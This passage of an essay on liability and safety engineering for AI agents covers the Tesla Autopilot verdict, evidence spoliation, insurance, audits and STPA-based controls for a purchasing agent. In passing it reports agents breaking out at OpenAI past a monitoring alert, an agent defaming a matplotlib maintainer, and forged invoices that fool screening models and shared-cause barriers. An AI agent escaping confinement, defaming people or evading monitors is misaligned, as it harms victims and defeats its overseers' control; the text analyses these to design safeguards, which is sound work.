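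In 2024 the plaintiffs recovered the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had it in storage. Tesla suggested switching it on to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected, because starting the computer could trigger updates that overwrote the evidence. He worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

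The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and had planned a path straight through them. Both sides thought this helped their case. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds, so a warning at that point might not have prevented the crash. But a driver watching the road would probably have seen the signs and reflectors earlier.

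The plaintiffs claimed design defect and failure to warn. They argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored their attention better and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at 70 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was 23.1 million. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share for Benavides's estate as 19.5 million. The jury added 200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total to about 243 million dollars. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle for 60 million.

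In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise-control braking, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. The car had given him one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 could have avoided the crash, and that punishing companies for imperfect safety features would discourage them from offering any.

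Tesla's argument about braking is strong, because a manufacturer can hardly be at fault for leaving out something that nobody could build. The argument is weaker for the other two features, because General Motors had been selling a system since 2017 that worked only on mapped motorways and watched the driver with a camera. That system is evidence that the alternative design was feasible, though it does not prove that either feature would have stopped McGee.

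Tesla also objected to how much the jury had heard about the missing data. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, and she ordered the company only to reimburse the plaintiffs for retrieving it. She later ruled that the issue had no bearing on punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue that Tesla's handling of the data showed that it knew the car was defective. Tesla replied that its conduct after the crash could not make the car more or less defective. It has a point, since strict liability concerns the product. The missing data may well have hurt Tesla's case more than the data would have if Tesla had produced it, though nobody can know how much the issue influenced the jury.

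In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed and in November was still asking the appeals court to set the verdict aside (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026), so the award could still shrink or disappear. Tesla has meanwhile settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits, according to Jalopnik.

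### How courts treat destroyed evidence

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party should have kept. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules governs the spoliation of electronic records. It applies when a party should have kept a record because it expected a lawsuit or was already in one, the party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and no other source can replace what was lost. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair that harm. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the record.

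The intent requirement protects people who lose data by accident, but it also protects much carelessness. eDiscovery Law's *No Sanctions for Failure to Halt Automatic Deletion of Text Messages* describes a case in which the defendant's phone deleted his messages after 30 days and he did not turn off the automatic deletion. The court imposed no sanction because most of the messages were available elsewhere and it found no prejudice to the other party or intent to deprive it of the messages.

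Judges are harsher when a party defies their orders. In a different Florida case, the court ordered Tesla in 2023 to produce evidence, but Tesla did not hand over 123,000 pages of test reports and other material until July 2025. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes the judge's finding that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard". He granted sanctions, citing a Florida rule that lets a court treat disputed facts as proven against the disobedient party.

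### The incentive to record less

These rules apply to records that a company had and then lost or withheld. A company does not break them by never making a record, and it usually does not break them if its system deletes logs before anyone complains. Product liability can therefore give developers a reason to record less.

Suppose a developer's agents have 100 accidents a year, each causing 40,000 euros of damage, and a defect caused 30 of them. If the developer keeps complete logs, those 30 victims can prove their claims and it pays 1.2 million euros. Without logs, perhaps ten of them succeed, along with five claimants whose accidents had another cause that the developer can no longer prove, and it pays 600,000 euros. If courts presumed a defect whenever logs were missing, the developer could lose all 100 cases and pay 4 million euros.

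The figures are invented, and developers have other reasons to keep logs, such as fixing their products and defending themselves, as Tesla did with its record of the warnings to McGee. A company can also keep its records but make them harder for others to obtain. The hacker in the Benavides case says that Tesla has since restricted access to crash data so much that he could not recover it from a car today. This is only his account, but an AI agent's victims may have this difficulty from the start. The Benavides plaintiffs found their evidence in a computer that the police had kept, but if an agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer may hold the only full record.

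The Product Liability Directive solves only part of this problem. The presumption for failing to disclose evidence applies only to evidence "at the defendant's disposal". This excludes logs that never existed and logs that the developer lawfully deleted before the homeowner sued, which she has three years to do from the time she knows of the damage, the defect and the party responsible. A recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) adds that a product without legally required logging functions should be presumed defective. From December 2027, this could help claimants in lawsuits over high-risk systems, which the AI Act's logging duty covers. The heating agent is probably not high-risk, so its developer could log nothing and avoid both presumptions.

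Courts or legislators could close the gap by presuming a defect when a developer lacks records that a careful developer would have kept. Gervais and Nay proposed similar adverse inferences for disputes about intent. A small developer might lose a case because a disk failed, so it should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, such as tests on a preserved copy of the model. The presumption should also cover only a short list of records, including the agent's instructions, its tool calls and the version of the model. Otherwise developers would have to keep everything their customers typed, which would put those customers' privacy at risk.

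## Whether liability and monitoring make companies more careful

A presumption against developers that keep no records would help some victims win compensation. It might also prevent accidents, depending on how developers respond. Senator Hawley expects companies to take more care if they have to pay for harm. Economic theory supports this view if victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay. With AI agents, one or both of these conditions often fail.

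### How liability is supposed to work

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses a company that can make an accident less likely by taking care. If the company spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x). An accident does harm h, so the total cost to society is x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The best level of care minimises this total. Beyond that level, another euro of care prevents less than a euro of expected harm.

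Suppose a company runs an agent that maintains its customers' databases. If the agent deletes one, the customer loses 1,000,000 euros. The company can do nothing about this. It can take moderate care, by testing the agent on copies and limiting its access. Or it can take high care, by also having an employee approve every change. All the figures are invented and apply to one year, in euros:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of a deletion | Expected harm | Total |
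|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Moderate | 20,000 | 4% | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| High | 60,000 | 3% | 30,000 | 90,000 |

Moderate care is best for society. It costs 20,000 euros and reduces the expected harm by 60,000 euros. High care costs another 40,000 euros but reduces the expected harm by only 10,000 euros more.

If the company has to pay for all the harm, its costs are the same as society's, so it chooses moderate care because that costs it the least. No official needs to know which precautions are available or what they cost.

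### When the company escapes or cannot pay

Now suppose the customers trace the harm to the company only with probability q. The company then expects to pay 100,000q without care and 20,000 + 40,000q with moderate care, so taking no care is cheaper whenever q is below one third.

A company that can pay at most A, including any insurance, has a similar reason to be careless. Without care it expects to pay 0.10A, and with moderate care 20,000 + 0.04A, so it takes no care if A is below about 333,000 euros. Lawyers call such a company "judgment proof". The company's own expected costs are:

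| Care | Pays for all harm | Customers trace one deletion in four | Can pay at most 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Moderate | 60,000 | 30,000 | 32,000 |
| High | 90,000 | 67,500 | 69,000 |

The two problems can also combine. A company that can pay at most 600,000 euros, and whose victims trace only half the deletions to it, is in the same position as one that can pay at most 300,000 and is always held liable. The first company takes no care, although it would have done so if it had faced only one of the problems.

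Inability to pay matters most for start-ups and for individuals who run a program like OpenClaw at home. OpenAI could easily pay a million euros. But researchers took four months to connect the RubyGems packages to OpenAI, which suggests that tracing can fail with a company of any size.

So far the example has assumed strict liability. Shavell shows that a negligence rule better preserves the incentive to take care, because a careful company then pays nothing for the harm. In the example, moderate care would cost the company 20,000 euros and free it from liability. It would therefore take care even if it could pay only 300,000 euros, or if its customers traced only one deletion in four. It would become careless only if it could pay less than 200,000 euros, or if customers traced fewer than one deletion in five.

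This advantage depends on victims being able to prove carelessness. If they could prove it only half the time, the company with 300,000 euros would expect to pay 15,000 for taking no care, which is less than the 20,000 that care costs. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) questions whether negligence has the advantage that the earlier literature claimed for it.

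A negligence rule also does little to discourage a company from running a dangerous agent at all. If the database agent earns 50,000 euros a year before the costs of care and accidents, society would be better off without it, because those costs total at least 60,000. Under negligence, the company takes moderate care, keeps a profit of 30,000 and leaves its customers with an expected loss of 40,000. Strict liability would make the company stop running the agent, provided it could pay the damages.

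### Higher damages for harm that is hard to trace

A simple remedy for poor tracing is to increase the damages when victims do identify the company. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The usual formula divides the harm by the chance of punishment. *Deterrence and Damages* gives the example of a 25 per cent chance, for which the ideal penalty is four times the harm. The company with the database agent would then pay 4,000,000 euros for one deletion in four. Its average payment per deletion would equal the full harm, so it would choose moderate care again.

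No court knows the chance that a company will escape liability, but in this example a rough estimate would be enough. If victims trace one deletion in four, any award between about 1.4 million and nearly 16 million euros would make moderate care the company's cheapest choice. Awards near the top of that range, however, could lead the company to give up an agent whose benefits exceed its risks.

Higher damages also make hiding more profitable. Suppose the company takes moderate care and could halve its chance of being traced by leaving identifying labels off its agents' requests. This would save it 5,000 euros a year under ordinary damages but 20,000 under quadruple damages. Courts could reduce this temptation by awarding only ordinary damages against a company that reports the incident itself. This fits the theory, because such a company hasn't tried to escape liability. Under that rule,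 OpenAI would have had a financial reason to tell the RubyGems maintainers about the packages in May, if it knew about them.

The formula doesn't solve the problem of inability to pay. If the company can pay only a million euros and ordinary damages already come to at least that much, quadrupling them doesn't increase what it pays.

### Punitive damages for near misses

No company could pay for a large enough disaster. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in Noema that compensation for a million deaths would bankrupt the company that built the AI system. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it, a company has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm could be.

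Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens, because they may be unable to pay for all the harm afterwards. Suppose a weakness in a developer's agents has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that does 100 billion euros of harm. The expected harm is 100 million euros, but if the developer can pay at most 2 billion, its expected payment is only 2 million. Now suppose the same weakness has a one in ten chance of first causing a smaller accident. If the court adds a billion euros in punitive damages for that accident, which the developer can afford, the developer's expected payment rises to about 100 million, roughly equal to the expected harm.

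Weil concedes that the proposal will not deter enough if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a disaster. For example, if an agent behaved well until it could do great damage, a court would have nothing to punish beforehand.

In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could also give companies a strong incentive to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of the large one. He would therefore award these punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the risk of disaster. The invoice fraud would not qualify, because telephoning the supplier does not reduce catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in might, because stopping the test after the first alert, or confining the agents better, would also help against more dangerous agents.

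That seems a sensible restriction, but the court would still have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If one expert puts it at one in 1,000 and another at one in 10,000, the damages would be either a billion euros or 100 million. American courts would also face a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be lawful. If the small accident had done a million euros of harm, a billion-euro award would be a thousand times the compensation.

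### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance makes more money available to victims and can also make a company with few assets bear the cost of its risks. A company that can pay only 300,000 euros will probably not buy full cover voluntarily. If it is careless and uninsured, it expects to pay 30,000 euros a year. If it took moderate care and bought full cover at a fair premium, it would pay 60,000 euros a year, 20,000 for the care and 40,000 for the premium, because most of the premium would cover losses that its customers would otherwise bear.

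If the law requires full cover, the company's level of care depends on whether the insurer can check its precautions. An insurer that can check them will charge 100,000 euros for no care, 40,000 for moderate care and 30,000 for high care. The company then faces the full costs from the first table and chooses moderate care. Otherwise, the insurer has to charge the same premium whatever the company does, so the company saves 20,000 euros by taking no precautions. The insurer will expect this and charge 100,000.

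In the second case, compulsory insurance can cause accidents. An uninsured company that can pay 500,000 euros would take moderate care, because that would cost it 40,000 euros a year rather than 50,000. Once insured, it gains nothing from care that the insurer cannot see. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with a nuclear plant. The insurer may be able to check that the utility has installed safety equipment, but not how well it trains its operators.

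An AI insurer would have the same difficulty. It could check fairly easily that a purchasing agent cannot pay a new account without approval, but would find it much harder to learn how carefully a developer had trained its model or whether staff acted on warnings. An inspector visiting OpenAI in June 2026 could have confirmed that its monitoring tool worked, but could not have known that staff would let the test continue after the tool's alert.

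Weil still includes insurance in his proposals. According to Harvard College's announcement of his talk (2026), the amount a developer must carry would increase with the potentially dangerous capabilities of its models. This would require the most insurance from the developers that could do the most harm, but it doesn't solve the problem of observing how careful they are.

The law could instead require companies to have a minimum amount of money before they run a risky agent. Shavell (2005) notes that this keeps out companies that would have run it only if the benefits exceeded the harm they could be made to pay for, but also shuts out some useful ones. His earlier article imagines a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of harm, but has an expected harm of only $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people willing and able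 to pay for the expected harm. A similar rule for AI would favour large developers and could shut out the volunteers behind many open-source agents.

Courts or legislators could also extend liability to a richer party that has some control over the agent. A start-up's agent usually runs on a large developer's model, and that developer could refuse to supply customers who skip basic tests. But the developer would then have to supervise thousands of customers, and might decide to serve only the big ones.

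### The new AI exclusions

Many American insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from ordinary business policies, often using standard wording drafted by the Insurance Services Office. One of its new optional forms, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. In these policies, that term includes defamation and some breaches of privacy. If a business had been running the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, a policy with this exclusion would probably not have paid for a defamation claim.

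A broader form, CG 40 47, also excludes bodily injury and property damage, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including computer code. Almost any agent built on a language model fits that definition. If an AI agent controlling a hotel's heating let the pipes burst and a guest slipped on the ice, the hotel might have to pay the guest out of its own money.

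Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more and more insurers apply to state regulators to use these forms. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. Neither source gives the number of policies affected, so it is unclear how many companies have lost cover.

An exclusion gives a rich company more reason to be careful, because the company must pay for accidents itself. A company with few assets has little more to lose than before, and its victims can no longer collect from the insurer. The exclusions also apply equally to a hotel that tested its agent and one that did not. Charging the careful hotel a lower premium would do more for safety, but insurers would need data on how often agents cause harm, which they may not have. They may also fear that one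 faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

These exclusions make no difference to the manufacturing company, because general liability policies cover claims by other people for the listed injuries, and the company lost its own money. It would have to buy separate cover for fraud or cybercrime.

### A shared fund, as for nuclear reactors

Private insurers were also unwilling to cover the worst nuclear accidents. The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has since amended, requires the operator of each large American nuclear plant to buy about 500 million dollars of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about 160 million dollars for each of its reactors. The act caps liability at the combined total, roughly 16 billion dollars, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

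A similar fund for AI would guarantee victims some money even if the company at fault went bankrupt. The cap is a drawback, because victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it. Estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident in Japan are several times the American limit.

Sharing losses can also make each member less careful. Suppose five companies like the one with the database agent agree to share every loss equally. Each then bears only 200,000 euros of a loss it causes, which is below the 333,000 threshold above which taking care is worthwhile, so none takes care. Each company pays 100,000 euros a year, when it would have paid 60,000 if all five had taken moderate care. To avoid this, the members have to inspect one another or charge careless members more.

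After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American reactor operators set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. Developers of AI models compete more directly than electric utilities and would not want rivals to examine how they train their models, so an independent body would have to do the inspections. The government also licenses every reactor, so it knows who would have to contribute, but it has no list of the people who run open-weight models.

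### Workers' compensation and fatal accidents

In theory, liability makes a company more careful if the company pays for the harm it causes, but theory doesn't predict how large the effect is. Workers' compensation provides some evidence of its size. Most American employers must have insurance that pays injured workers whether or not the employer was careless. A large employer's premium depends mainly on its own injury record, so it saves money by preventing injuries. A small employer's premium is closer to the average for its industry.

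Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, used a 1982 household survey and new federal data on deaths at work to examine how the death rate varied with the benefits workers could receive. The effect of higher premiums on employers appears to have outweighed any loss of care among workers due to higher benefits. They estimate that without workers' compensation, the death rate would have been over 20 per cent higher.

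The evidence is observational, so places with generous benefits may have been safer for other reasons. The data also did not include a period without workers' compensation. The result still supports the theory in a setting where its conditions hold, because a death at work is hard to hide, the employer is known, and the insurer pays.

Insurers could probably rate AI deployers this way for frequent, visible losses such as wrong payments. Rating them for rare accidents would be harder, because a careless company may have a clean record for years. An agent's record also becomes less informative when the developer replaces the model, whereas a factory's machines may stay the same for a decade.

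### What happened after aircraft makers lost their liability

In 1994, Congress exempted the makers of small aircraft from product liability claims once an aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that accidents then fell, although one might have expected an increase. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 and estimated that the exemption reduced an aircraft's yearly chance of an accident by about 11 per cent, from a base of 0.74 per cent.

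They obtained almost the same estimate for aircraft that turned 18 after 1994, for which the manufacturer's liability ended at different times. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, which makes it less likely that old aircraft were becoming safer anyway. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok gives a larger reduction of 13.6 per cent for the published version of the study.

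The study measured the behaviour of pilots and owners, who could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay after a crash. They flew less at night, and more of them wore seat belts and filed flight plans. These results do not show that manufacturers are just as careful without liability, because the aircraft were at least 18 years old when the exemption applied, and it could not change how well they had been designed and built.

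The study's lesson for AI concerns deployers like the manufacturing company, which would have less reason to telephone suppliers to check new bank details if it could recover every stolen payment from the agent's developer. Dividing the loss according to fault gives both companies a reason to be careful. The study does not justify exempting developers from liability, because an AI developer can change its model after selling it. It also does not apply to a stranger whose database an agent deletes, since the stranger can usually do little to prevent the deletion.

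Liability can also make people keep using older, more dangerous products. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the small-aircraft industry's liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They conclude that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent, and that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent during 1981–2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

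If liability made commercial agents much more expensive, some users might similarly switch to free ones that they run themselves with fewer safeguards. The comparison is weaker for old and new versions of the same agent, because a new model isn't necessarily safer than the one it replaces, and a more capable model can do more damage.

### Electronic logs in lorries

Monitoring could make companies more careful even if nobody sues them. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all American articulated lorries have had to carry a device that logs the driver's working hours and is hard to tamper with. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, mainly by keeping tired drivers off the road.

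Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019), in *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, found no evidence that accidents decreased. A later version of their study used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. It compared small carriers with eight large ones that had installed the devices years earlier and so had little to change. University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* gives these results for carriers with a single lorry:

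| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Violations of the limits on working hours | 43% fewer |
| Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding | 26% more |

Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen, probably because drivers who earn more by covering more miles drove faster once they could no longer work longer than the law allowed. Crashes are much rarer than violations, though, and the data cover less than nine months after the rule took effect, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

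Electronic logging devices, which record drivers' hours, improved compliance with the legal limits, especially when those limits were strictly enforced. The MH&L News article *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the worst violations fell by roughly 36 per cent at first, and by more than 50 per cent under strict enforcement.

A company that logs its agent's payments will probably also enforce its payment rules better. But if it still expects the same number of invoices to go through each day, it may save time on something the log doesn't record, such as by giving the employee who approves payments less time for each one. The log would then show that she had approved every payment over the limit, even though the checks had become worse. An auditor should therefore also look at how much money the company loses to wrong payments, as the researchers looked at crashes.

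### Independently paid auditors in Gujarat

Heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally hires and pays its own auditor. Auditors often charged less than it would have cost to take the measurements, which suggests that they did not always take them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For half of them, chosen at random, they made four changes:

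1. The factory had to use an auditor assigned at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring.
3. An independent agency repeated a random fifth of the auditor's readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and still reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from the experiment having more honest auditors.

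The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories improved most, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Better audits might have achieved little without those penalties.

Because the researchers chose the factories at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of workers' compensation, aircraft and lorries. They introduced the four changes as a package, so the study cannot show which mattered most. Gujarat already had rules on paper against dishonest auditors, including decertification and a limit of three consecutive years with the same factory, but those had not been enough.

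AI companies have promised the White House that they will accept outside audits. If they choose and pay their auditors, they will recreate the conflict of interest that the experiment removed. Even the investigators from METR and Redwood, who accepted no fee from OpenAI, worried whether companies would invite them back.

The main difference from Gujarat is that instruments exist for measuring smoke but not for measuring how safe an AI agent is. Auditors could still check some narrower claims in the same way. One auditor could test how often a purchasing agent pays forged invoices, and a second could repeat a random fifth of the tests on the same version. Auditors could also compare a sample of logged payments with the bank's records. A regulator would have to pay the auditors, assign them and act on their findings.

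### Evidence from AI companies

No published study seems to have measured whether liability has made AI companies more careful. OpenAI became more cautious in some ways after the Hugging Face break-in, improving its monitoring and holding back a model that did not meet its safety standards. But it made these changes before any court had ordered it to pay for the break-in, and it also had to consider its customers, its own security and possible new laws. OpenAI's response to the lawsuit mentions its decision to hold back the model, which shows that the company considers the decision useful in court but does not show that the lawsuit prompted it.

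Some companies have responded to the risk of liability by limiting what they might have to pay, which does not in itself reduce accidents. Developers have written contracts that make the customer responsible for an AI system's mistakes. Tesla has settled several Autopilot lawsuits since losing the Benavides case. Settling avoids the risk of further verdicts but does not change the cars. These companies may also have improved their products.

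The effect on developers will be difficult to measure because they sell much the same model everywhere. A developer that improves its agent because of Californian law will probably improve it in Texas too, leaving researchers without a comparison group. Companies that use agents should be easier to study, because there are more of them and they often operate in one place. A researcher could survey them in California and elsewhere, before and after a change in the law, and ask how many require a person to confirm new bank details. Counting incidents alone would be misleading, because a company that starts to monitor its agents properly will discover more incidents.

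## How safety engineering prevents harmful actions

A company that decides to be careful, whether because it fears a lawsuit or for another reason, still has to work out which precautions to take. Engineers commonly define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, as Al-Refai and colleagues note in their survey of agents for critical systems. This definition allows some risk, so somebody has to decide which harms matter and how rare they must be before engineers can design against them.

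In the invoice fraud, the e-mail system, the agent and the bank all did what they were set up to do. Many engineers start by asking which part could break, but Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which no part breaks. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or a machine gave an order that was unsafe in the circumstances, often because it was based on wrong or late information.

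### STPA on the purchasing agent

STPA begins with the losses to avoid. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI agents by listing everyone the agent affects, identifying what each of them values, and treating the opposite as a loss. The manufacturing company values its money, so a payment to the wrong party is a loss. The supplier values prompt payment, so a late payment is also a loss. If late payment were not on the list, a purchasing agent that never paid anybody would count as the safest.

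Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The manager sets the rules, the agent orders payments and the bank carries them out. Information comes back through invoices, bank statements and complaints. The diagram already shows two weaknesses. The agent learned the account number from the same e-mail that asked for the money, and the real supplier was certain to notice a wrong payment eventually but took two weeks.

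The analyst then goes through the agent's orders and asks how each could be unsafe. STPA distinguishes four ways:

| How the order is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The agent does not hold an invoice with changed bank details |
| It should not have been given | The agent pays an account that the supplier has not confirmed |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays first and checks the bank details afterwards |
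| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent keeps paying instalments after the contract has ended |

An unsafe order can have any of several causes. The agent might pay an unconfirmed account because it believed a forged note, because someone had edited the supplier's file, or because an employee approved the payment without seeing the account number. Warning the agent about forged notes would address only the first cause. A constraint on the whole system addresses all three by blocking payments to a new account until the supplier has confirmed the account through a channel other than the invoice.

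### Building the constraints in

If the constraint is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent may ignore it. Doshi and colleagues want a separate program to check each tool call before it takes effect, using four kinds of rule. For the purchasing agent, these could be:

| Rule | Application |
|---|---|
| Block | Payments to accounts that are not on the approved list, and any attempt by the agent to edit the list |
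| Require | A telephone call to the supplier's old number after any change of bank details |
| Allow without asking | Payments of up to 5,000 euros to accounts confirmed more than 30 days ago |
| Ask a person | Larger payments, and all payments to recently confirmed accounts |

The first rule applies the principle of least privilege, under which the agent gets only the access it needs. The agent needs to read the list of accounts but not to change it, so it is given read-only access. It then cannot add the fraudster's account, however convincing a forged note is.

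The third rule makes the fourth more useful. An employee who handles 240 payments a day has two minutes for each. If 95 per cent of them go through without her, she has 40 minutes for each of the other 12.

A spending limit reduces the loss when the other rules fail. The company's limit of 50,000 euros did not stop a fraud of 40,000. A limit of 5,000 euros on payments to new accounts would have reduced the loss from this invoice to 5,000. The fraudster could still get 40,000 by sending eight invoices, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

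Payments should also be reversible where possible. The company could hold every payment to a new account for three days, during which anyone could cancel it. The delay alone would not have prevented this fraud, because the supplier complained only after two weeks, so someone at the company would also have to phone the supplier during those three days.

Doshi and colleagues developed their approach using a calendar agent that reschedules meetings and emails the people affected. In their example, the agent moves a meeting that clashes with a medical appointment and reveals the appointment to the user's colleagues, even though nobody has attacked the agent. The researchers wrote a formal model of the agent and used a program to search every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private information when the model had no rules. After the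 researchers added rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people.

An exhaustive search gives stronger assurance than a sample of tests, but it covers only the model of the agent. The researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in real software. The result also depends on correct labels. If someone marks the medical appointment as public, the rules will not block it. Doshi and colleagues concede that the approach suits agents with one narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that may be asked to do anything.

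### What STPA found at a typical AI developer

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent that works inside an AI company. They had no access to a real company, so they pieced together a typical one from laws, research and developers' published safety documents.

One of the methods, which checks whether a planned system has someone in charge of each task, produced about 50 findings. The published documents assigned nobody in particular to set access policy, assess catastrophic risk, pause or restrict the AI system, or report incidents. They named someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it.

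The researchers also found that a correct command can be useless if it comes too late, and that everyday variations in how people work can gradually weaken a safeguard even though nothing fails outright. For example, a reviewer who learns to trust the agent's code may read it a little faster each month.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have given someone these powers without saying so publicly, and that other analysts might have drawn the system differently. But OpenAI's handling of the 27 June alert somewhat supports the finding about pauses. In its plan of action after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI promised to clarify who may decide to pause or end such activity.

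An earlier study, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), similarly concluded that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Both studies show that STPA produces a longer and better organised list of things to prevent, but neither shows that it reduces accidents. The list is useful only if the company acts on it.

The work is also slow, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost, rather than any lack of value, as the main obstacle to using STPA. Having a language model do the analysis would be cheaper but would add new hazards. When the researchers applied STPA to such a tool, they found that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description, and that the tool could send out a report with unresolved errors.

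### Barriers that fail together

Suppose the company has two barriers against forged invoices. A second AI model screens each invoice, and an employee approves the payment. Each barrier misses one forgery in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss one forgery in 10,000 (100 × 100).

They may not be independent, though. Perhaps the employee reads only a summary written by the screening model, so a note that fools the model fools her too. Suppose a tenth of each barrier's failures have a cause that defeats both. The shared cause then strikes with a probability of 0.001, and each barrier fails for its own reasons with a probability of 0.009. The chance that both fail is about

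0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081,

or one in 925. The pair is almost 11 times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggests, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

A third barrier with the same weakness would only improve the figure to about one in 1,000. Halving the share of common failures while keeping two barriers would improve it to about one in 1,700. So the company should replace one barrier with something quite different. A telephone call to the supplier's old number is a good choice because it relies on neither the e-mail nor an AI model.

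For this company, even one in 925 is good enough, because if it receives one forged invoice a year, it can expect to pay one every 925 years. But a large AI developer whose agents test two such barriers 10,000 times a day should expect one breach a day if the barriers are independent and about 11 with the shared cause.

Artifactory was a shared cause of this kind at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents used this server both to exchange messages and to get online. OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls.

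These calculations treat failures as random, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 per cent of malicious messages and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Mainly for this reason, Doshi and colleagues prefer rules that block an action outright to models that classify it as suspicious or not.

### How many clean tests are enough

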